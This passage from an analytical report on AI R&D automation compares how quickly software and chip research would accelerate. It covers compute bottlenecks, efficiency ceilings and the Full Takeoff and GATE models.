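Nvidia's figure covers salaries as well as equipment. TSMC's figure is mostly for chip production, since the machines needed for a new process are then used for years to make chips for customers. At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to raise its spending to between $52 billion and $56 billion. A chip researcher doesn't need all of that money, but someone has to spend it before a better manufacturing process reaches many AI developers. A better circuit design needs much less money, because an existing factory can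 make the chip.

Software researchers can also get more equipment at short notice. An AI company can move chips from serving customers to running experiments within a day, at the cost of some revenue, and it can rent more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about a tenth or somewhat more of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the company could still get more by outbidding other users. Chip engineers have fewer options. Their test wafers compete with customers' orders for time on the same machines, and a lithography machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can only be used to make chips.

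### Unlimited AI engineers with the same equipment

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson made what he called a wild guess that hardware research would progress about 100 times as fast if AI could do all of its cognitive tasks and companies could run unlimited AI engineers but had no additional equipment. His equivalent figure for the output of the whole economy was about 6.

The number depends on how important equipment is and how well extra thinking can replace it. Davidson gave equipment a weight of 30% in hardware research. With the same kind of average that he used for research tasks, and labour growing without end while equipment stays fixed, the most that research effort can multiply is:

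maximum effort = (weight of equipment)^(1/ρ)

With a weight of 0.3 and a ρ of −0.25, the maximum is about 120, close to Davidson's guess for the maximum. His best guess for how well one research task substitutes for another is a ρ of −0.5, which lowers the maximum to 11 at the same weight.

For software, the Full Takeoff Model uses computation for experiments in place of equipment. AI workers can choose and interpret experiments, but they can't replace the chips that run them. The next table applies the formula to both fields. The 50% weight for computation in software research comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and the two-thirds weight is Ho and Whitfill's estimate from spending.

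| Substitution | Hardware, equipment 30% | Software, computation 50% | Software, computation two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.25 | 120 | 16 | 5 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 11 | 4 | 2.3 |
| ρ = −1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

By this arithmetic, unlimited AI labour would advance chips more than algorithms, because thinking is a larger share of chip research. This conflicts with the usual view that software is the field with few physical constraints.

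The comparison is only fair if ρ is the same in both fields, and it may well differ. A software researcher who runs short of chips can test an idea on a smaller model, but a process engineer who needs to know whether a new material works at full scale has fewer ways to shrink the test. The table also assumes unlimited labour, which neither field will have while people still do part of the work. It still shows why so much of the debate over the software loop concerns experiments.

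### Do experiments limit the software loop?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, state the economists' version of the objection. They hold the supply of chips fixed and assume AI does all the thinking. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between thinking and research computation. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and the usual test of whether r exceeds 1 applies. If σ is below 1, the fixed chip supply caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if algorithms got easier to improve as they got better, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough to keep it accelerating.

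Economists usually estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is below 1 across industries. If this also holds inside AI laboratories, the software loop would gradually stop without more chips.

Davidson replied in a 2025 essay that the industry estimates are a poor guide to a laboratory whose labour has grown a thousandfold, because they come from firms with only somewhat more or less capital per worker than their competitors. He added that such a laboratory would reorganise its work. There are many ways to improve an AI system, and some, such as better scaffolds, need few large experiments.

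In a further reply, based on the history of the field, Davidson and Houlden argue that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have many more chips than they used to, but the biggest runs have grown too, so a company can't run more experiments of that size than before. Software improved anyway, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r only from 4 to 3 when they adjust it for a future in which computing power for experiments stops growing.

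But the growing supply of chips mattered a great deal in that history if smaller experiments produced most of the discoveries. A company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can still run hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of that model's size, and each of those is also 100 times as large as before.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computation substitutes for researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should respond to such a change by buying far more computation per researcher. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a 2.58% rise in computation per employee.

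The second model differs from the first only in assuming that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run, rather than on the amount of computation. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the largest runs have grown so quickly. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

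So the same 27 observations imply either no bottleneck or an absolute one. Neither result is very solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation another way in the first model, they estimated σ at 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the critical value of 1, while the original was above it.

The second model has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation and assumed that it was always a third of training computation. That assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-size experiments in every year, so the data can't show what a company would have achieved by running more of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The later estimate for OpenAI also suggests that research used about nine times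 as much computation as training in 2024, rather than a third as much. An error of that size would be harmless if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

Researchers' guesses suggest that computation is a moderate bottleneck. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers said that with a tenth of the computation they would progress about 40% more slowly. If computation were an absolute bottleneck, they would progress 90% more slowly. But these researchers were imagining a laboratory like their own with fewer chips. With a thousand AI workers for every person, each worker would have far fewer experiments to learn from, so the shortage would slow progress more.

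Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right. A randomised experiment that gave research teams different amounts of labour and computation would provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running one or, as a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

Computation constrains research less while AI does only part of the work, because people still limit how many useful experiments are proposed. But AI agents also use chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share had started very low. If it keeps rising, a company will have to choose between running more agents and running the experiments those agents propose.

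More agents may not be the better choice. In METR tests described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors estimated that their own work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The tests used agents from mid-2026, and newer ones may make more progress before levelling off.

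### How cheaper chips help software research

If experiments do limit software research, the hardware loop becomes more important. In the formula above, doubling the computation available for experiments doubles the maximum research effort, for example from 4 to 8, whatever the value of ρ. A chip with twice the FLOP/$ provides this doubling at the same cost. If thinking substitutes well for experiments, software researchers can manage without better chips for longer.

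A company wastes this advantage if it uses better chips to train a flagship model that is twice as large. An experiment near that size then also needs twice the computation, so the company can run no more such experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms have the same drawback, because they make the experiments and the flagship model more effective in the same proportion. To run more frontier-size experiments, the company must increase its research computation faster than the computation it uses for its largest training run.

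So far, chip research has supplied only a small part of the extra computation. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, as Biological Anchors assumed, then measured in doublings, better price-performance accounts for a bit under a quarter of that growth. The rest comes from spending more on chips.

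Spending can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI companies might "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity doesn't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments. They also cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. If spending growth slows before AI can do all the research, software researchers will depend more on improvements in FLOP/$ to run additional experiments.

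### Algorithms that need large computers

Chips may also limit software progress because some algorithms, such as the transformer, help most in large training runs. If much of past software progress came from such algorithms, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give, because the innovations partly overlapped.

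Next they trained models of different sizes. Most of the innovations gave about the same proportional saving at every size, but the transformer's saving grew with size. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. By extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage.

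A change in how developers divide computation between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain of 3,360-fold, measured in doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain was only about 20-fold. They compare this with 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law, so with a small, fixed amount of computation, algorithms improved no faster than chips.

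The result also makes software progress harder to define, because the measured rate depends on the baseline model. A series of growing models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but no more efficient relative to an ordinary transformer. The algorithm is the same throughout the series and only the training runs get larger, so an r estimated from the first comparison would be too high.

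The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would suit a model with several hundred times as many. The multiples are sensitive to small changes in the fitted trend, although the two scale-dependent changes kept the majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the trends by 25%. They did not test improvements in training data, and their study ends before developers began training models to reason at length. The study is therefore strong evidence that one very important algorithm depended on scale, but weaker evidence about the algorithms that AI agents are finding now.

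Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case that makes the consequence clear. Let T be training computation and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100 and A at 10, C is 1,000. Raising A to 100 raises C to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until someone buys more chips. If A has already reached at least 200, doubling T to 200 then raises C to 40,000, because the larger computer can use the better algorithms.

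In such a world, the gains from hardware would look like software progress. The best algorithms would also be hard to find with a small computer, since they may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old ones, until someone tries them at full size. That would favour the companies with the most chips.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as many academics already do. This is plausible, and there's some evidence on how much slower progress would be. In image recognition, efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's usual measure, but every 16 months when OpenAI held the level of performance fixed. Davidson and Houlden use that ratio to reduce r from 3 to 1.7 for a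 laboratory with a fixed supply of hardware, a larger cut than the one they make for the lack of new experiments.

### How far software can improve

Even with plenty of chips, algorithms can't improve forever. For example, no program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a physicist. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first do all AI research, training efficiency will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, which is between a million-fold and ten million billion-fold.

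They assume that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, so 30 years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. They also suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they put the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

Then they ask how much better than a human brain a learning system could be, and guess a multiple for each possible improvement.

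| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More experience than a lifetime allows | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of it relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human traits | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

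Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. The upper figure is reduced to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain brings the range to 6 to 16 factors of ten.

Neither end of that range is reliable. The first row alone covers four factors of ten, and it assumes that a rule for training transformers also applies to the brain, which may not be true. Davidson and Houlden call the ceiling a massive uncertainty and point out that the gains would be far larger than any on record. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 in predicting text fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or just under three factors of ten.

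The estimate is of how much more a company could achieve with a given amount of training computation. Davidson and Houlden think there may be much less room to reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. The software loop gains partly by doing the same work on fewer chips, and it could run out of those savings while more capable models were still possible.

Progress would also slow long before software reached the ceiling. In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, and acceleration ends. With the ceiling 11 factors of ten away, that would happen after roughly two of them. The steady fall is an assumption, but some decline is hard to avoid if the ceiling exists.

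### How far chips can improve

The physical limits of chips are better understood than the limits of learning. Every operation uses energy, and chip designers can reduce that energy only so far. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how efficient conventional silicon chips could become, accounting for the energy needed to switch transistors and move data, and for the current that leaks through the transistors. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. Newer chips have already achieved some of that improvement.

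Different technology could make chips more energy-efficient than today's. Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. How far today's chips are from that limit depends on how many bits an operation erases. If a 16-bit operation erases 1,000 bits, a chip at the limit could do about 3.5 × 10^17 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1.4 × 10^12. The gap is about 250,000-fold (5.4 factors of ten), or about 25,000-fold (4.4 factors of ten) if each operation erases 10,000 bits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle beat this limit, but nobody has built a competitive computer that works that way.

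Improving energy efficiency alone would raise FLOP/$ only slightly today, because chips are so expensive that electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the total. Making chips 200 times as energy-efficient without making them cheaper would then raise FLOP/$ by only about 11%. If the price of chips also became negligible, the remaining electricity cost would be a two-thousandth of the original total. FLOP/$ could then improve at most about 2,000-fold, or 3.3 factors of ten, unless electricity also became cheaper.

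No physical law sets a minimum price for a chip, and part of the current price is profit. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its 2025 financial year, so on average customers paid about four times what its products cost to supply. Competition could therefore raise FLOP/$ several-fold without any research. Most of the remaining cost is in equipment, factories and skilled work, and nobody knows how far AI and robots could reduce it.

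Software therefore seems to have more room to improve than hardware, with 6 to 16 orders of magnitude remaining compared with roughly 2 to 5. But the low end for software is close to the high end for hardware, and the hardware estimates are much better supported.

### Which limit comes first?

Neither loop is likely to reach its limit before full automation. Davidson and Houlden measure the room for software improvement from the point when AI can do all AI research, so on their estimate that room is still there when partial automation ends. For chips, a 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings, which would take 19 years at one doubling every 2.5 years, or almost five years if AI made chip research four times as fast. In the Full Takeoff Model's central case, going from 20% to 100% automation requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which comes from software, chips and spending combined.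 Chips would probably have to contribute less than a 100-fold increase.

Limits on individual parts of training will matter sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is best at this kind of easily scored work. The researchers expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it's good at and progress then slows because the other parts haven't changed, as in Amdahl's law.

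The hardware ceiling also limits how long the high returns to chip research can last. At an r of 5, a 2,000-fold improvement in FLOP/$ would take only a little more than two doublings of research effort. The lowest estimate of the room left for software improvement is 6 factors of ten, which would take 16 doublings at an r of 1.25. If conventional chips have only 3.3 factors of ten left, the historical r of 5 must fall a long way during the period that forecasters apply it to, unless a new kind of chip replaces them. The hardware loop could therefore start with better returns but lose that advantage after a few doublings of effort, when most of the possible software improvement still remains.

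## Why does software research pay off first, and when could hardware overtake it?

Software research pays off first mainly because algorithms already improve much faster than chips, so software gains more if AI speeds up both fields by the same percentage. Software discoveries also reach users sooner. Because hardware has a higher r, extra research could eventually improve chips more than algorithms, but those gains take years to build up.

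### Where growth comes from now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has recent figures for two of the three factors in effective compute, FLOP/$ and spending. AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, and the cost of training leading language models rises about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports separately.

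Estimates for software vary much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold a year. The table shows both rates for software.

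| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, higher estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Software, lower estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| FLOP/$ | 1.49-fold | 0.6 |
| Spending on the training run | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |

Software supplies 40% to 52% of the total growth, while better price-performance supplies only 12% to 15%. If AI made research in both fields 50% faster, software would gain an extra 0.8 doublings a year, even on the lower estimate, compared with 0.3 for chips.

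The figure for FLOP/$ covers a short and uneven period. According to Epoch AI, FLOP/$ was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Over such a short period, a single chip generation or a change in Nvidia's profit margin can change the trend a lot.

FLOP/$ may also leave out some of the gains from better chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic. If better hardware explained the whole difference, useful work per dollar could be growing about 2.6-fold a year, close to the lower estimate for software, but that assumption is generous to hardware and the data cover only one year.

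### How fast is software improving?

Ho and colleagues arrived at the sixfold estimate by attributing to software whatever improvement in leading models extra computation couldn't explain. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation alone. The models within each family differed in size but shared a training method.

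Each family had only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes algorithmic gains are equally large at every scale, because there was too little data to test that assumption.

Small experiments give a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is probably too low for leading laboratories because it leaves out fine-tuning, companies' unpublished methods, and anything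 that helps only in large training runs.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a higher figure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Such overestimates make software progress look slower than it is because they attribute gains from algorithms to computation. But Kaplan gives no yearly rate for the table.

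Software progress may also have sped up in 2026. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Both larger training runs and better algorithms reduce this error. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of what the models can do did not accelerate nearly as much.

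The jump may simply be a burst of delayed progress rather than a new trend. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. This explanation fits the timing well, and it seems unwise to extrapolate a sevenfold acceleration from a few months of one company's models.

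Some of the measured progress in algorithms, such as the gain from the transformer, depends on training runs getting larger. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this barely inflates the rates that AI companies see, because he guesses that they measure progress every few months. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they get only about 1.5 times as large in three months, which adds little to a new algorithm's measured gain. Comparisons that span many years are inflated more. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

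Threefold a year is a reasonable value for the calculation that follows. It lies between the results of the small experiments and the sixfold estimate, and it's based on the cost of running models, which determines how many AI workers a company can afford.

### Doubling research effort in both fields

Suppose research effort in both software and hardware suddenly doubles, and stays at twice the level it would otherwise have had. The calculation below estimates how far ahead of its old path each technology would be after one year and after five. It is a new calculation that uses published parameters.

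Set the technology A to 1 at the start and let it grow at a steady rate g on the old path, so that it equals e^(gt) after t years. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the parallelisation penalty λ be 1. The research equation then says that effort on the old path must rise just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty β:

δL = g·e^(βgt)

Doubling L doubles the right-hand side, so on the new path:

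dA/dt = 2g·e^(βgt)·A^(1−β)

Multiplying both sides by β·A^(β−1) turns the left side into the growth of A^β, which is easy to add up over time:

A^β = 2e^(βgt) − 1

On the old path A^β is e^(βgt). Dividing the new path by the old one and taking the root gives the gain:

gain = [2 − e^(−βgt)]^(1/β)

The gain starts at 1 and ends at 2^(1/β), or 2^r. At first it grows at the rate g, regardless of β. So the field with the faster baseline rate of progress leads in the first months, but the one with the higher r leads in the end.

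For software, threefold growth a year gives a g of 1.10, and a β of 1 matches the estimate of r from OpenAI's staff and computation. For hardware, 49% growth a year gives a g of 0.40, and a β of 0.2 matches the estimate from Moore's law. The last column delays the hardware gains by two years, because a finished design takes about a year to ship and the new chips take roughly another year to become most of the fleet.

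| Years after the doubling | Software gain | Hardware gain, no delay | Hardware gain, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.62 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 3.3 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| In the end | 2 | 32 | 32 |

Hardware overtakes software after about 21 months without the delay, and after four years with it. By four years, nearly all of software's gains from the doubling have arrived, while hardware's have barely begun.

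The rate of progress differs in the same way. Both fields start out progressing twice as fast as they otherwise would have. A year later, software progress is only 20% faster than it would have been, because better algorithms have made further improvements harder to find. Chip research is still 86% faster.

A one-time doubling of research effort eventually improves chips more than algorithms because effort in chip research was already growing more slowly. With these parameters, software research effort doubles every seven or eight months anyway, so an extra doubling eventually puts algorithms seven or eight months ahead of schedule. At threefold growth a year, that is a factor of two. Chip research effort doubles only about every 8.7 years, so an extra doubling eventually puts chips 8.7 years ahead, which is a factor of 32 at 49% growth a year.

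### How firm is the crossing date?

The date moves a good deal when the inputs change. In the next table, each row changes only what it names.

| Change to the example | Hardware overtakes, no delay | Hardware overtakes, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| Software improves 1.9-fold a year | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Software improves 6-fold a year | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Software r is 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
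| Software r is 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Hardware r is 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Software effort rises fourfold, hardware effort twofold | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| λ is 0.4 in both fields | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Software r is 1.8 and hardware r is 1.5 | never | never |

The speed of software progress on its own makes little difference to the date once there is a delay. Faster progress brings the software gain sooner, but when r is 1 the gain still stops at two.

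In practice, though, the speed of software progress and r are linked. If software improves sixfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort has grown no faster than people thought, then each doubling of effort must have produced more improvement. In that case r would be about 1.6, and hardware would overtake software after 5.7 years with the delay. So evidence that software is improving faster than expected should also raise estimates of r.

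A lower r for hardware matters for a similar reason. The value of 5 comes from decades in which chip research grew slowly. If research on AI chips now grows 30% a year, as in the earlier illustration, the current growth of FLOP/$ implies an r of about 1.5. An extra doubling of effort would then eventually improve chips only 2.9-fold. If r for software is 1.8, the same doubling would improve algorithms about 3.5-fold, and hardware would never catch up. Both values are within the range of the evidence, so hardware may never overtake software.

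The assumption about λ is the weakest part of the example. With λ at 0.4, the value that *GATE* uses for software, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.3 times as fast at first. Both fields then take longer to reach the same eventual gain. The delay is greater for hardware, which was already slow, so the crossing moves to year eight.

Equal doublings are also unlikely, since AI does more of the work in software research. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If 26% were the share of tasks in Davidson's formula, AI would raise research effort by at least 35%. Suppose, as a pure guess, that AI does 10% of chip research and so raises effort there by 11%. Hardware would still end up further ahead of its old path than software,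 at 1.7 times that path compared with 1.35 times for software. But it would take about 12 years to overtake software, including the delay.

Twelve years is much longer than partial automation is likely to last. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, going from 20% to 100% automation took about five years, and Chan and colleagues describe tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If hardware overtook software in year four, that could still fall within Davidson's five years. By mid-2028, however, the improvements from even a doubling of chip research today would barely have reached data centres.

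### Bottlenecks, ceilings and feedback

The example assumes that research effort doubles as a whole, but AI would add only labour, not the chips needed for software experiments or the test wafers needed for hardware research. If computation has a weight of two thirds in software research and equipment has a weight of 30% in hardware research, the simplest formula for combining them with labour implies that doubling labour alone raises research effort by 26% in software and 62% in hardware. Hardware then overtakes software in about year three rather than year four. This result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments in each field, which nobody has measured properly.

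Limits on chips, by contrast, cap the gain from hardware research. FLOP/$ grows on the old path too, so a 32-fold gain on top of decades of ordinary progress would require a very large total improvement. If conventional chips can improve at most 2,000-fold, the faster path reaches that limit after about 13 years, when chips are about 12 times as good as on the old path. The gain then shrinks as the old path catches up. The 32 in the table is therefore out of reach without a new kind of chip, but the limit doesn't affect whether hardware overtakes software in the first decade.

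The example's biggest omission is feedback, because it doubles research effort only once. Software would feed back into research first. After one year, the same chips could run 1.67 times as many AI workers as on the old path, while the first improved chips would still be a year away from the data centre. Some of those workers could do chip research, where r may be much higher, so early software gains would help hardware too.

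This feedback is weak while people still do much of the research, but it could become very strong near full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, with no other bottlenecks, software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That is shorter than the two-year hardware delay, so gains from chip research would come too late to catch up unless that research had started years before.

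## What do models that contain both loops find?

A model includes feedback between the two loops only if software, chips and spending all affect one another. In the best-known model of this kind, chips and algorithms improve at nearly the same pace until AI can do everything. In a later model, hardware research has five times the weight of software research in the long run.

### The Full Takeoff Model

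Davidson's Full Takeoff Model runs in short time steps. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the output of research and of the wider economy in one step determines the chips, algorithms and level of automation in the next. For his 2023 Open Philanthropy report, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. The table gives the median doubling time of each quantity at four dates before AI could do all cognitive tasks.

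| Time before full automation | FLOP/$ doubles in | Software doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Software was slightly ahead for most of the decade. In the last row, 0.3 and 0.2 years correspond to 10-fold and 32-fold growth a year, but rounding could account for much of that difference. Davidson also took each median separately, so the figures in a row can come from different runs. Chips may have been far ahead in some runs and algorithms in others.

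Hardware and software start out improving at similar rates because hardware had four times the returns to research (r) but about a fifth of the growth in research input. Davidson calculated each rate by multiplying r by the growth rate of cumulative research spending, which is everything a field has spent on research so far. For chips this spending had recently grown about 5% a year, and 5 × 5% gives 25% growth in FLOP/$, or a doubling every 2.8 years. For software he expected 25% growth in spending, and 1.25 × 25% gives 31%, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

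Chip companies could raise their research budgets. Davidson guessed that yearly spending would grow 17% a year once investors and governments took AI seriously, which at an r of 5 would eventually make FLOP/$ grow 85% a year. But if cumulative spending grows 5% a year, the industry has already spent about 20 times its current annual budget, so larger budgets change the total slowly. He calculated that it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10% a year.

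The slow start for software was a cautious assumption. Most measurements available in 2023 suggested that algorithms in particular fields doubled in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson followed Biological Anchors in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that would lead to general AI, and he estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Once AI began to help, it sped up hardware and software research by similar amounts, because the model has a single setting for how easily AI can automate either.

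Later data show software improving faster than hardware rather than at the same rate. At threefold growth a year, software efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, while FLOP/$, growing 49% a year, doubles about every 21 months. Software progress is about four times as fast as Davidson assumed, but research inputs at OpenAI were also growing about five times as fast as he assumed for the field, so the implied r is still near 1. The largest change is in the initial speed of software progress.

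Davidson also tested which inputs mattered most for the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Returns to software research were among the top seven, and returns to hardware research were not. That doesn't mean hardware contributed little. He moved each input between its slow and fast values, and his range for hardware was fairly narrow. According to *GATE*, he estimated hardware returns at 5.2 from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. (These data are also more relevant to AI than the transistor counts that end in 2014.)

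World output took the longest to double at all four dates, although its growth sped up more than either technology's between the first two. In the model, growth in output raises spending on training one for one, so if the economy grows 7% a year rather than 3%, training budgets grow four percentage points faster. This adds little until AI does a large part of ordinary work. Davidson thought even the growth rates in the table were too high, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work.

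### Who pays for the research?

Davidson set the growth of research budgets by hand and called these assumptions "hacky". In Epoch AI's 2025 model, *GATE*, an imaginary planner for the whole world instead divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, chip research and software research to maximize the long-run value of consumption.

Both kinds of research follow the usual research equation, but with money as the input. Epoch AI started with a λ of 0.4 for researchers and reduced it to 0.14 for dollars, since doubling a budget doesn't double useful research labour. At these settings, doubling spending in either field speeds up its progress by about 10% at first. Ignoring any ceilings, the doubling eventually makes chips about 3.5 times as good as they would otherwise be, and algorithms about 1.35 times as good.

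A doubling costs far more in hardware, though, because the default settings start with $100 billion a year of chip research and $5 billion of software research. Software also starts out improving faster, at 70% a year compared with 27.5% for chips. With these numbers, the first extra dollar adds about 50 times as much to the growth rate of software as to that of chips. That multiple is much too high for 2026, because Epoch AI based the $5 billion on researchers' pay alone, and OpenAI's research computation alone cost more than that in 2025. If the true figure is $50 billion, the multiple falls to about five.

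Software has the advantage of improving existing chips as well as new ones, and the model's equation for effective compute, C, includes this:

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of software) − δ·C + (new chips) × software

The first term covers the whole stock of chips. The second is the loss from chips that wear out or become obsolete, which Epoch AI sets at 30% a year. Hardware research affects only the third term, by increasing how much computation each dollar spent on new chips buys.

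Expanding the stock quickly is also expensive. By the model's formula, adding half the existing stock of computation per year costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and adding it twice as fast costs 10 times the ordinary price. This penalty applies even when the growth comes from better chips. If FLOP/$ doubles while a planner is adding half the stock a year, the same budget buys only about 36% more new computation, instead of 100% more. Doubling software efficiency does not incur this penalty.

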